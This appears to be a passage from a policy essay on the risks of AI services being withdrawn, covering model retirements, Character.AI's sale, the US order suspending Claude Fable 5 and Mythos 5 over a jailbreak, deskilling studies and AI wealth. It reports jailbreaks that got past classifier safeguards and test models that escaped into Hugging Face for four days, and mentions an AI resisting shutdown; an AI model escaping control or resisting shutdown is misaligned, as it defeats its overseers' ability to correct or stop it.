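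OpenAI could have learned earlier from dedicated companion apps how users react to such losses. When the Soulmate app shut down in 2023, its users described the loss as a deletion, a departure or a death, and some tried to recreate their companions on other services. That year Replika's maker also removed erotic role-play, and users reacted as if their companions had died. Lai discusses both cases. Replika's users, like the ChatGPT subscribers whose messages went to another model, lost something they valued while the service continued. A duty of continuity that only required a company to keep its servers running would not have helped them.

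According to Wu, *Deprecation as Dispossession* (Luo and Chen Ying Claude, 2026) describes discontinuing a model as a form of dispossession that disrupts people's relationships and ways of working, and argues that existing legal and ethical frameworks do not adequately address such losses.

Dispossession implies that users lost something of their own. They did spend time learning how the model behaved, and much of that effort lost its value when OpenAI retired it. But they never owned the model, and a permanent claim to it would also be a claim on OpenAI's computers and staff. One reply, suggested by Reich's work on welfare, is that society can create property-like rights where people need them to be independent. This is persuasive for someone who needs a particular system to earn a living or get around safely, but less so for someone who prefers an old model and could manage with a new one.

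OpenAI could have released GPT-4o's weights, as some protesters asked, so that people could run the model themselves. But then OpenAI could not have recalled it, no matter how much harm the model caused.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A company that has run out of money may be unable to honour any duty to continue its service. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI characters, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users.

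In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, which still needs court approval. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the service will keep running and that the buyer will receive users' data, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

For adult users, this is a better result than Soulmate's users got, at least for now. But they did not choose the new owner, which will be able to raise the price, change the characters or close the service. It will also have a record of what people confided to the characters. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

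Privacy and continuity conflict here, because a companion can remember its user under a new owner only if that owner gets the conversations. Asking users whether to transfer or delete their conversations would let each of them decide which mattered more. Users under 18 will not have this choice. Their accounts are excluded from the sale, which keeps their conversations from the buyer but presumably also ends whatever access they still had.

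## The US order that shut off Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as its most capable public model. Three days later, Anthropic switched the model off for every customer worldwide because of a US government order, although it wanted to keep selling it. The customers had broken no rules, and the order did not cover American customers.

### Nineteen days without the model

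Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. He ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order applied to foreigners in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

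Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, which included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

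By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique that had worried officials. Anthropic says the classifier works in more than 99% of cases. The company had also promised the government early access to powerful new models, prompt reports of serious security problems, and staff and computing capacity for testing. Some of these commitments extended work already under way, so it is hard to tell how much the government gained from the order.

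Customers got back a slightly different product. The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and passes them to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users also complained that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions.

### The government's concern and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but he did not describe the evidence. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave a fuller account, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents alongside Anthropic's. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak (a way to get past a model's safeguards). He said the jailbreak gave users something that could operate as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused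 when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It later reported that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. If those tests are right, switching off Fable 5 did very little to prevent that attack.

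The tests don't address the risk that someone would soon find a worse jailbreak. On the day Fable 5 came out, Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that his team had made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak", according to The Stack. A universal jailbreak would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities instead of one. Anthropic says nobody has found one for Fable 5, but it expects people to eventually find them for models in general. The government's concern was therefore reasonable, though much the same concern applied to other companies' models.

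Some observers suspected that officials wanted to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon had already labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The government later asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, which is some evidence that Anthropic was not its only target. But when officials can act by private letter without stating their evidence, it is very difficult for anyone else to judge their motives.

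### Who else can withdraw a benefit

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government over the order on 23 June. The company said it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Even if it did, the contract bound Anthropic and not the Commerce Department. Even a strong contractual claim against a provider therefore gives a customer little protection when someone else can order the provider to stop.

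A benefit is therefore at least as easy to withdraw as the least secure part of its supply. A small business may get its AI service from a software company that rents a model from an AI developer, which rents computers from a cloud company that depends on a chip maker, and governments can intervene at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five parties could each end the service, and that each has an independent 2% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of losing the service that year is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10%. Switching to a rival helps only if the rival doesn't depend on the same parties, and every American AI company answers to the same Commerce Department.

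A department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 intervenes earlier in the supply chain. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Moonshot, one of these developers, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot's users don't deal with the data centres or the Commerce Department, and may never learn why an improvement came late.

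The chip rule is public and applies to a whole class of suppliers, so companies can read it and plan. The June order was a private letter to one company, but it also put pressure on the others. Under an executive order issued that month, developers may voluntarily show the government their most advanced models before release. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part, S&P Global (2026) reported. Developers that saw Fable 5 disappear overnight may feel pressured to do so.

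### What customers and other governments lost

Legion's developers include Canadians working from Canada, so the order would have cut them off even if Anthropic had kept serving Americans. Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It was asking a court for urgent help, so it had reason to describe its losses in strong terms. It had also used Fable 5 for only three days and could still use Opus 4.8.

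For most customers the withdrawal loss was probably small for the same two reasons, although some missed the model badly. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that many people had learned to love it in just three days. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products had to find every system that used it and redirect the requests. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* also advised them to check their users' nationality. The order would have done far more damage if it had come a year after launch.

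The order also cut off people who were using the models to make software safer. They included cyber defenders from allied countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), and the UK's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

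Many European politicians concluded that they needed a better fallback. The EU gets more than 80% of its digital technology from outside its borders, and the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Nine days before the order, the European Commission had proposed a law to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The British government told the House of Lords that it was investing £1.6 billion in domestic AI capabilities, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Westminster Brief, 2026).

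Other Europeans think the continent cannot compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy, as The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports. A contract with Anthropic would have made no difference in June. Only a commitment from the US government could have helped, and a government can break its commitments in an emergency. Building a European model would not make access irrevocable either, since European governments could shut it off. But a French voter has some say over who governs France and none over who runs the US Commerce Department. (American customers did have a vote, and they lost Fable 5 as well.)

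Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that acting alone might give the United States more leverage for a while but encourage its allies to depend on it less. That fits Liu and Yang's model of trade disputes, but Europe may need many years to build good substitutes for the best American models.

### The safety case for revocability

The best argument for keeping AI services revocable is that some will turn out to be dangerous. Testing before release can't find every fault. Anthropic, two governments and several outside organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and Amazon's researchers still found a way around them.

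When a company runs a model on its own servers, a fault can affect all its users at once, but the company can also fix it for all of them at once. Anthropic, for example, added the new classifier to Fable 5 without any customer having to install it. The control that lets a company make such repairs also lets it withdraw the service, so if nobody could withdraw a benefit, nobody could correct it either. This argument would apply even more strongly to an AI system that resisted being shut down because people relied on it.

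Events soon gave the argument more support. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and roamed the internet for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let a federal agency order leading AI companies to add ways to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. An opinion article in CyberScoop objects that such switches are themselves a security risk. An attacker who gained control of one could presumably shut down services that hospitals or power companies need.

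Safety justifies giving a government the power to stop dangerous services, but it is a much weaker reason to let the government use that power at its discretion. Withdrawing a model on weak evidence harms its users and may protect nobody. Anthropic accepted this distinction in its reply to the order, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed such a power, with outside assessment of the risks and protection against political favouritism.

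Anthropic has an obvious interest in a slower procedure. A government may sometimes need to act before it can explain itself, since an attack could be over before a hearing began, and describing a jailbreak in public would help people use it. Those are good reasons to let officials suspend a model first, but a judge who can see secret evidence could still review the decision promptly afterwards.

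### How a product recall differs

American law already has a procedure for removing dangerous consumer products from the market. Most recalls are voluntary agreements between the manufacturer and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. If the manufacturer refuses, the Commission must normally offer it a hearing before ordering a recall, though in an emergency it can ask a federal court to act quickly.

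| | Compulsory product recall | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | A defect that creates a substantial risk of injury | An unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence |
| Independent check | A hearing, or a court in an emergency | None beforehand |
| Public explanation | A notice describing the hazard | None at first, because the letter was private |
| Remedy for customers | Repair, replacement or refund | None required |
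| How it ends | The company carries out an approved remedy | Negotiation, with no published criteria |

Six days after the order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked about most of these gaps. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026), they asked what standard Lutnick had applied, what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, and what would persuade him to restore access. They also asked whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first. Sacks says it had, while a member of the House of Lords said the company got less than 90 minutes. Lieu, one of the four representatives, introduced the bill for a shutdown power a month after the letter.

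Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence and avoids the delay of making a public rule. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Kessler testified that the departments that normally review export licences had not reviewed this decision, and that the law did not require them to.

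The department may also have lacked the authority to issue the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised companies for years that using software remotely was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a fixed list of countries, yet he applied it to foreigners from every country. He lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which left a court little time to settle the question. Short withdrawals of access are therefore hard to challenge, and a government can still threaten another one.

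The order was also poorly suited to its purpose. A recall removes a faulty product from everyone it might hurt, but Lutnick's order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while cutting off a British hospital. Nationality is relevant if the danger is foreign espionage, but it is a crude test, and a spy can lie about it.

### Open weights as irrevocable access

Neither a government nor the developer can remotely switch off a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treated the June order as a threat to this kind of openness. It warned that AI could change from a mass-market product to a scarce resource controlled by a few.

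Publishing Fable 5's weights would have been very risky. Its classifiers are separate from the model, so people could run a downloaded copy without them. They could also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, publishing one would have been nearly the same as publishing the other. Anthropic could not have added its new classifier to copies on other people's computers or monitored those copies for misuse.

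An open-weight model can protect people against the loss of a hosted model even if it is less capable. Suppose a company's hosted model is worth 100 to a customer, an open model is worth 80, and switching costs 5. If the hosted model is withdrawn, the customer loses only 25, whoever withdrew it. Developers could therefore keep the power to withdraw their most capable models and publish each older one once its dangerous abilities are common elsewhere. In Anthropic's tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws as Fable 5, so withholding that ability no longer protected anyone.

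Someone would still have to judge when a model was safe to publish, and wrongly publishing a model is more serious than wrongly withholding it. If the June order was a mistake, most users had a slightly worse model for 19 days, but nobody can recall weights once they are published. This is a strong reason for caution with models that could help someone attack a power grid, and a much weaker one for a model that mainly translates documents.

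## How people perform after AI help is taken away

Ben, the translator who would lose most if his AI service disappeared, has not translated unaided for a long time. If his skills have faded from disuse, which researchers call deskilling, losing the service would hurt him more now than when he first subscribed. The provider could then demand more from him, even if the service has not improved.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a translator's work is worth 60 without AI and 100 with it. She uses AI for a year, then loses it, and the switch back to working alone causes no extra loss.

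| Her unaided work after a year with AI | Value | Withdrawal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to its old level | 60 | 40 |
| Falls below its old level | 45 | 55 |
| Improves, because she learned from the AI | 70 | 30 |

When AI help is taken away, a worker's output drops even if she has lost no skill. Measuring the effect on her skill means comparing her unaided work with what it would have been if she had never used AI. For a beginner, the comparison has to include whatever she would have learned by practising.

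### Trials with students and volunteers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school maths students in Turkey. One group practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers (Knowledge at Wharton). A control group had no AI. Practice grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor.

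None of the students had AI in the exam that followed. Those who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, those who had used GPT Tutor, the teaching version, did about as well as the control group, despite their large advantage in practice.

These students failed to learn a new skill rather than losing an old one. This also leaves people less able to manage without AI, but it is weak evidence of what happens to experienced workers. GPT Base also gave the right answer only 51% of the time, and students copied its mistakes, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Current models rarely get school maths wrong, so they would teach fewer errors, but students would also have less reason to check the answers.

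In a more recent set of trials, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 Americans online and randomly gave some of them GPT-5. To avoid the problem of wrong answers, they put the solution to every problem in the AI's instructions. Partway through, they removed the AI without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone.

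| Share of final problems solved | Had used AI | Never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues dropped people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by asking the AI. This removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the control group lost more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before the AI was available. Both groups then lost about the same share, and the gap shrank to 6 points.

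People who had used AI also skipped more of the final problems, although in the second experiment this difference could easily have been due to chance. Liu and colleagues think that quick answers make unaided work feel slower and harder than it used to. But participants earned the same amount however many problems they solved. People whose income depends on the work would presumably try harder, so they may give up less readily after a real withdrawal than participants did in the experiments.

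How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. However, people chose how to use the AI, and the few who ignored it solved 89%, well above the control group. Ignoring the AI for ten minutes is unlikely to have improved their skill with fractions, so these groups probably differed in ability or effort, even though their scores before the experiment were similar.

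Other experiments have found no lasting effect either way. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI help improved people's results in a game, but they had no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. The exception was people who had often thought aloud while using the AI, who beat those who never had it by 1.8 discs a game. As a group, AI users still rated their own success in the unaided rounds more highly than the others did. If that happens at work too, people will overestimate how well they can work without AI and see less need to prepare for losing it.

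*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises several more studies. Karny and colleagues (2024) found that AI helped people while they had it, but that afterwards they had neither lost skill nor kept any learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that programmers who had AI while working with an unfamiliar software library learned less about it. Rani and colleagues found that, over four weeks, people's performance before each session's AI help did not rise above its starting level, and their performance on new questions immediately after the help steadily declined.

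Most of these experiments last minutes or weeks, and participants are usually tested immediately afterwards. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers the eleven quarters after ChatGPT came out, using millions of answers from a commercial learning platform. It finds that students spent less time on maths problems and learned less from them. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so the result depends on comparing problems that AI can easily answer with problems it can't easily answer, and supervised work with unsupervised work.

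### Doctors looking for polyps

The best-known evidence about experienced workers comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors couldn't save it for difficult patients. In examinations without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The fall remained after adjusting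 for patients' age and sex.

A 6-point fall would matter a great deal to patients, but there are several reasons to doubt that AI caused it. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 before. So the doctors were busier, and their patients may have differed in ways the records don't show. The rate also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, as often happens after an unusually good period.

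The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, down from 28.4% without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI's advantage in many randomised trials may come partly from doctors getting worse at unassisted examinations. But the lower rate even with AI could also mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, though the gap was small enough to be chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

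*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested how doctors performed after losing AI help. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost it. The study measured the share of patients in whom they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
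|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for which doctors did the examinations, the inexperienced doctors appear to have kept almost none of their gain. The unadjusted figures suggest they kept part of it, but the three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did few examinations in the final phase, which raised the group's average. Neither group's performance after AI was withdrawn differed significantly from its performance before AI was introduced. The margins of error for both groups also exclude a fall as large as the one in the Polish study, although the two studies counted different growths.

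The Norwegian result is reassuring, but the study has weaknesses. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and the inexperienced ones' normal improvement over that time could hide a loss of skill. Some of them did fewer than 20 examinations in the final phase. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

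Both studies could also be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on some days and may have become less watchful on the days without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that this effect may fade after AI is removed. If so, a permanent withdrawal would do less damage than the Polish figures imply, and most of the harm would come in the first few weeks.

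A few colonoscopy studies suggest that doctors' unaided performance can improve after they use AI. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found that their unaided detection rates did not fall, with the better doctors improving faster. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal, though doctors may improve over three years anyway. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

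### A better test

The Polish study compared detection rates before and after hospitals introduced AI, but had no comparison group of similar hospitals that did not introduce it. It therefore cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes over the same period. Suppose that detection fell from 28% to 22% at hospitals that introduced AI, and from 28% to 23% over the same months at similar hospitals that did not. AI would then explain only 1 of the 6 percentage points.

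Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for a period with AI and a period without it, in random order. This would keep most outside changes from biasing the comparison. But if skills take months to recover, doctors who started with AI would still have weakened skills during the period without it, and the trial would underestimate the harm.

A better study would assign some doctors to use AI for a year and others to work without it, then withdraw the AI. Both groups would examine the same recorded cases at the start, on the day of withdrawal, and one month and six months later. The results would show how much the doctors' ability to work without AI had declined and how quickly it recovered. The speed of recovery matters because a person threatened with losing AI has a much better fallback if their skill would return in two weeks than if it would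 take two years to rebuild.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the block about four weeks later. Programmers record much of their work publicly on the website GitHub, so economists could see how that work changed during the block.

In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before Italy blocked ChatGPT and the four after. They found no significant effect on Italian users' overall output, although these users resolved fewer of the problems reported in their projects. Less experienced Italian users became about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days after the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been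 slowing beginners down with its mistakes or distracting them.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the first version of the study, had a more alarming result. It found that Italians' software releases fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. It used a smaller sample and a rarer kind of event than the 2024 paper that replaces it.

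In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks. They estimate that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%, and that beginners' productivity fell most. They argue that four days is too short to see an effect on software projects, which take weeks. A longer study can detect slower effects, but it also leaves more time for something else to change in only one of the countries.

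Italians quickly found ways around the block. An index of Google searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped by 52 points on the first working day, then fell back over the next three. Use of a harder-to-block version of Tor, a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9% that week. GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard also remained available. The block was therefore a mild test of losing AI help, because the people affected had unusually good alternatives. A VPN could not have restored access to GPT-4o or Claude Fable 5, because the companies had switched those models off for everyone.

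These figures compare programmers' output without ChatGPT to their output while they had it, so none of them measures deskilling. ChatGPT was also only four months old at the time, so few people could have forgotten how to work without it. A similar block today might do much more harm, but we can't estimate how much from the Italian evidence.

### When an organisation loses its fallback

When a company or hospital loses access to an AI system, it often has to fall back on its staff. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) reviews research in which auditors who had mainly worked with decision-support software were worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience. In another study, finance professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do the work unaided.

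But an organisation can lose its ability to work without AI even if no employee loses a skill. For example, a firm with 40 auditors might adopt AI and stop hiring trainees. If 10% of the auditors leave each year, only 19 will remain after seven years. Tests might show that each of them is as skilled as ever, but the firm could do only about half of its old work without AI.

Rebuilding that capacity would take far longer than any notice period in the cases so far. Even the 76 days that OpenAI offered Cursor would be too short to train an auditor. A firm that had stopped training people could hire from its competitors, but not if they had all stopped too. Each firm has a reason to stop, because training is expensive and a rival can hire the trainee afterwards. The whole profession could therefore lose this capacity, even though every firm would prefer that somebody maintained it.

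There is very little direct evidence on how well organisations cope after losing their AI, and the studies above tested only individuals. I can only guess at the danger, but it probably grows slowly and is easy to miss, because staff who learned to work without AI retire a few at a time and the recruits who replace them may never have learned to.

Regular practice without AI is the obvious way to preserve skills, but it may not be enough. The Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, so if their skills really did decline, working unaided about half the time did not prevent it. Buijsman and colleagues recommend designing training to protect skills. Organisations may also need to keep hiring some beginners they could do without, so that they have skilled staff if AI is withdrawn.

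### Does it matter if the tool is always available?

Many people can no longer do long division, and few of them miss it. Buijsman and colleagues argue that depending on technology for one task can give people more control over their larger goals. A programmer who forgets how to write code unaided may lose nothing important if she can build better software with AI than she ever could alone. AI can also let people do things they could never do before. A blind man who uses it to read his own post has lost no skill. He would lose a lot if the AI were withdrawn, but mostly because he had gained so much from it.

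This is a strong objection to treating all dependence as harmful. Buijsman and colleagues accept it for coding and mental arithmetic, but worry more about people losing the ability to make decisions or form their own values. Some skills also matter because other skills build on them. Liu and colleagues point out that students who never master fractions will struggle with algebra, however good their calculators are. Someone who has lost a skill also may not notice when the AI gets the task wrong.

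Even when a skill is safe to delegate, the objection holds only while the tool is available. Providers can withdraw most AI services, whereas a calculator belongs to its user, costs little to replace, and works without anyone's permission.

Suppose that Ben would have to spend time worth 5 units a year practising to keep up his unaided skills, and that letting them fade would eventually add 40 units to his loss if the AI service were withdrawn. If there is a 2% chance each year that he loses the service, the extra expected loss is 0.8 units a year, so he is better off not practising. Practice would be worthwhile only if the chance rose above 12.5%.

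But Ben does not control that 2%, and the provider can raise it at any time. Once his skills have gone, the provider can demand up to 40 more from him than before in return for not raising it. Calling his lost skills harmless assumes that the provider will keep serving him on acceptable terms, which a revocable benefit does not guarantee. The objection is much stronger for a translator who runs an open-weight model on her own computer or has a legal right to keep her service.

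## Income paid out of AI wealth

Ben, the translator, could lose his living even if his provider never cut him off, because his clients would stop needing him if AI could do his whole job. If this happened to most workers, people without savings would depend on payments from whoever owned the AI systems, or from a government that taxed the owners. Those with no other income would have almost nothing to live on if the payments stopped, like the welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly*.

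### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, that governments and companies may stop investing in people once they no longer need human work. They invest now because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people can threaten a government's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that taxes wages benefits from schools and roads because they make workers more productive. A technology company that needs scarce programmers will offer them high salaries and perks such as free laundry. If AI did the same work more cheaply, that spending would bring no return. The argument overlaps with the one for gradual disempowerment, but it is mainly about who would still have a reason to spend money on people.

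Drago and Laine's main evidence comes from countries that get their revenue from oil or minerals instead of taxing their citizens' work, many of which have neglected their people. They expect AI to have a stronger effect because oil eventually runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and because an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials.

But oil states have treated their people very differently from one another. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and in both countries the same autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog, political scientists whom Drago and Laine quote, found that most Gulf monarchies built welfare states because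 they feared revolt. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has a wealth fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

These cases suggest that people can do well even if their government doesn't need their work, provided they have some other leverage over it. Drago and Laine reply that AI would weaken that leverage too. A government with AI surveillance and cheap drones could detect and defeat almost any uprising, and one that had bought off its people could later go back to repressing them. Their argument is weaker for established democracies, since they cite research finding that countries that were already fairly democratic avoided the political damage oil did elsewhere. The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, starts from a position more like Norway's than Equatorial Guinea's. Drago and Laine also concede in *The Intelligence Curse* that cultures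 and institutions can resist incentives for a long time.

### A promise the owners would break

Even owners who sincerely offered to share their wealth might be unable to make a credible promise to do so. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses this problem to explain why rich Europeans in the nineteenth century gave poorer men the vote, knowing that these men would use it to raise taxes.

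Here is a two-year version with invented numbers. The owners of AI earn 100 a year and the other citizens earn nothing. In year 1 these citizens are organised and angry enough to revolt. A revolt would destroy much of the wealth but leave these citizens with 30 a year. Taxes on the owners can raise at most 40 a year, because at higher rates the owners would hide their income. By year 2 the threat of revolt has passed.

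| | Citizens, year 1 | Citizens, year 2 | Citizens' total | Owners' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens revolt | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Owners pay and promise to pay again | 40 | 0 | 40 | 160 |
| Owners pay and give citizens the vote | 40 | 40 | 80 | 120 |

If the owners kept their promise, the citizens would get 80 and have no reason to revolt. But in year 2 the owners would have nothing to fear, so they would keep the money. The citizens expect this, so they value the whole offer at only 40. They revolt to get 60, and the owners lose everything. Giving citizens the vote solves the problem, because they can then set the tax themselves in year 2. The owners end up with 120, which is less than they would like but better than nothing.

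The result changes if the threat of revolt is likely to return. If it returned in year 2, the owners would pay 30 to prevent a revolt. If the chance of a new threat is q, the offer without the vote is worth 40 + 30q, which is more than 60 when q is above two-thirds. A frequent threat can therefore make promises believable. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, created a welfare state without giving workers real political power, while Britain and France extended the vote.

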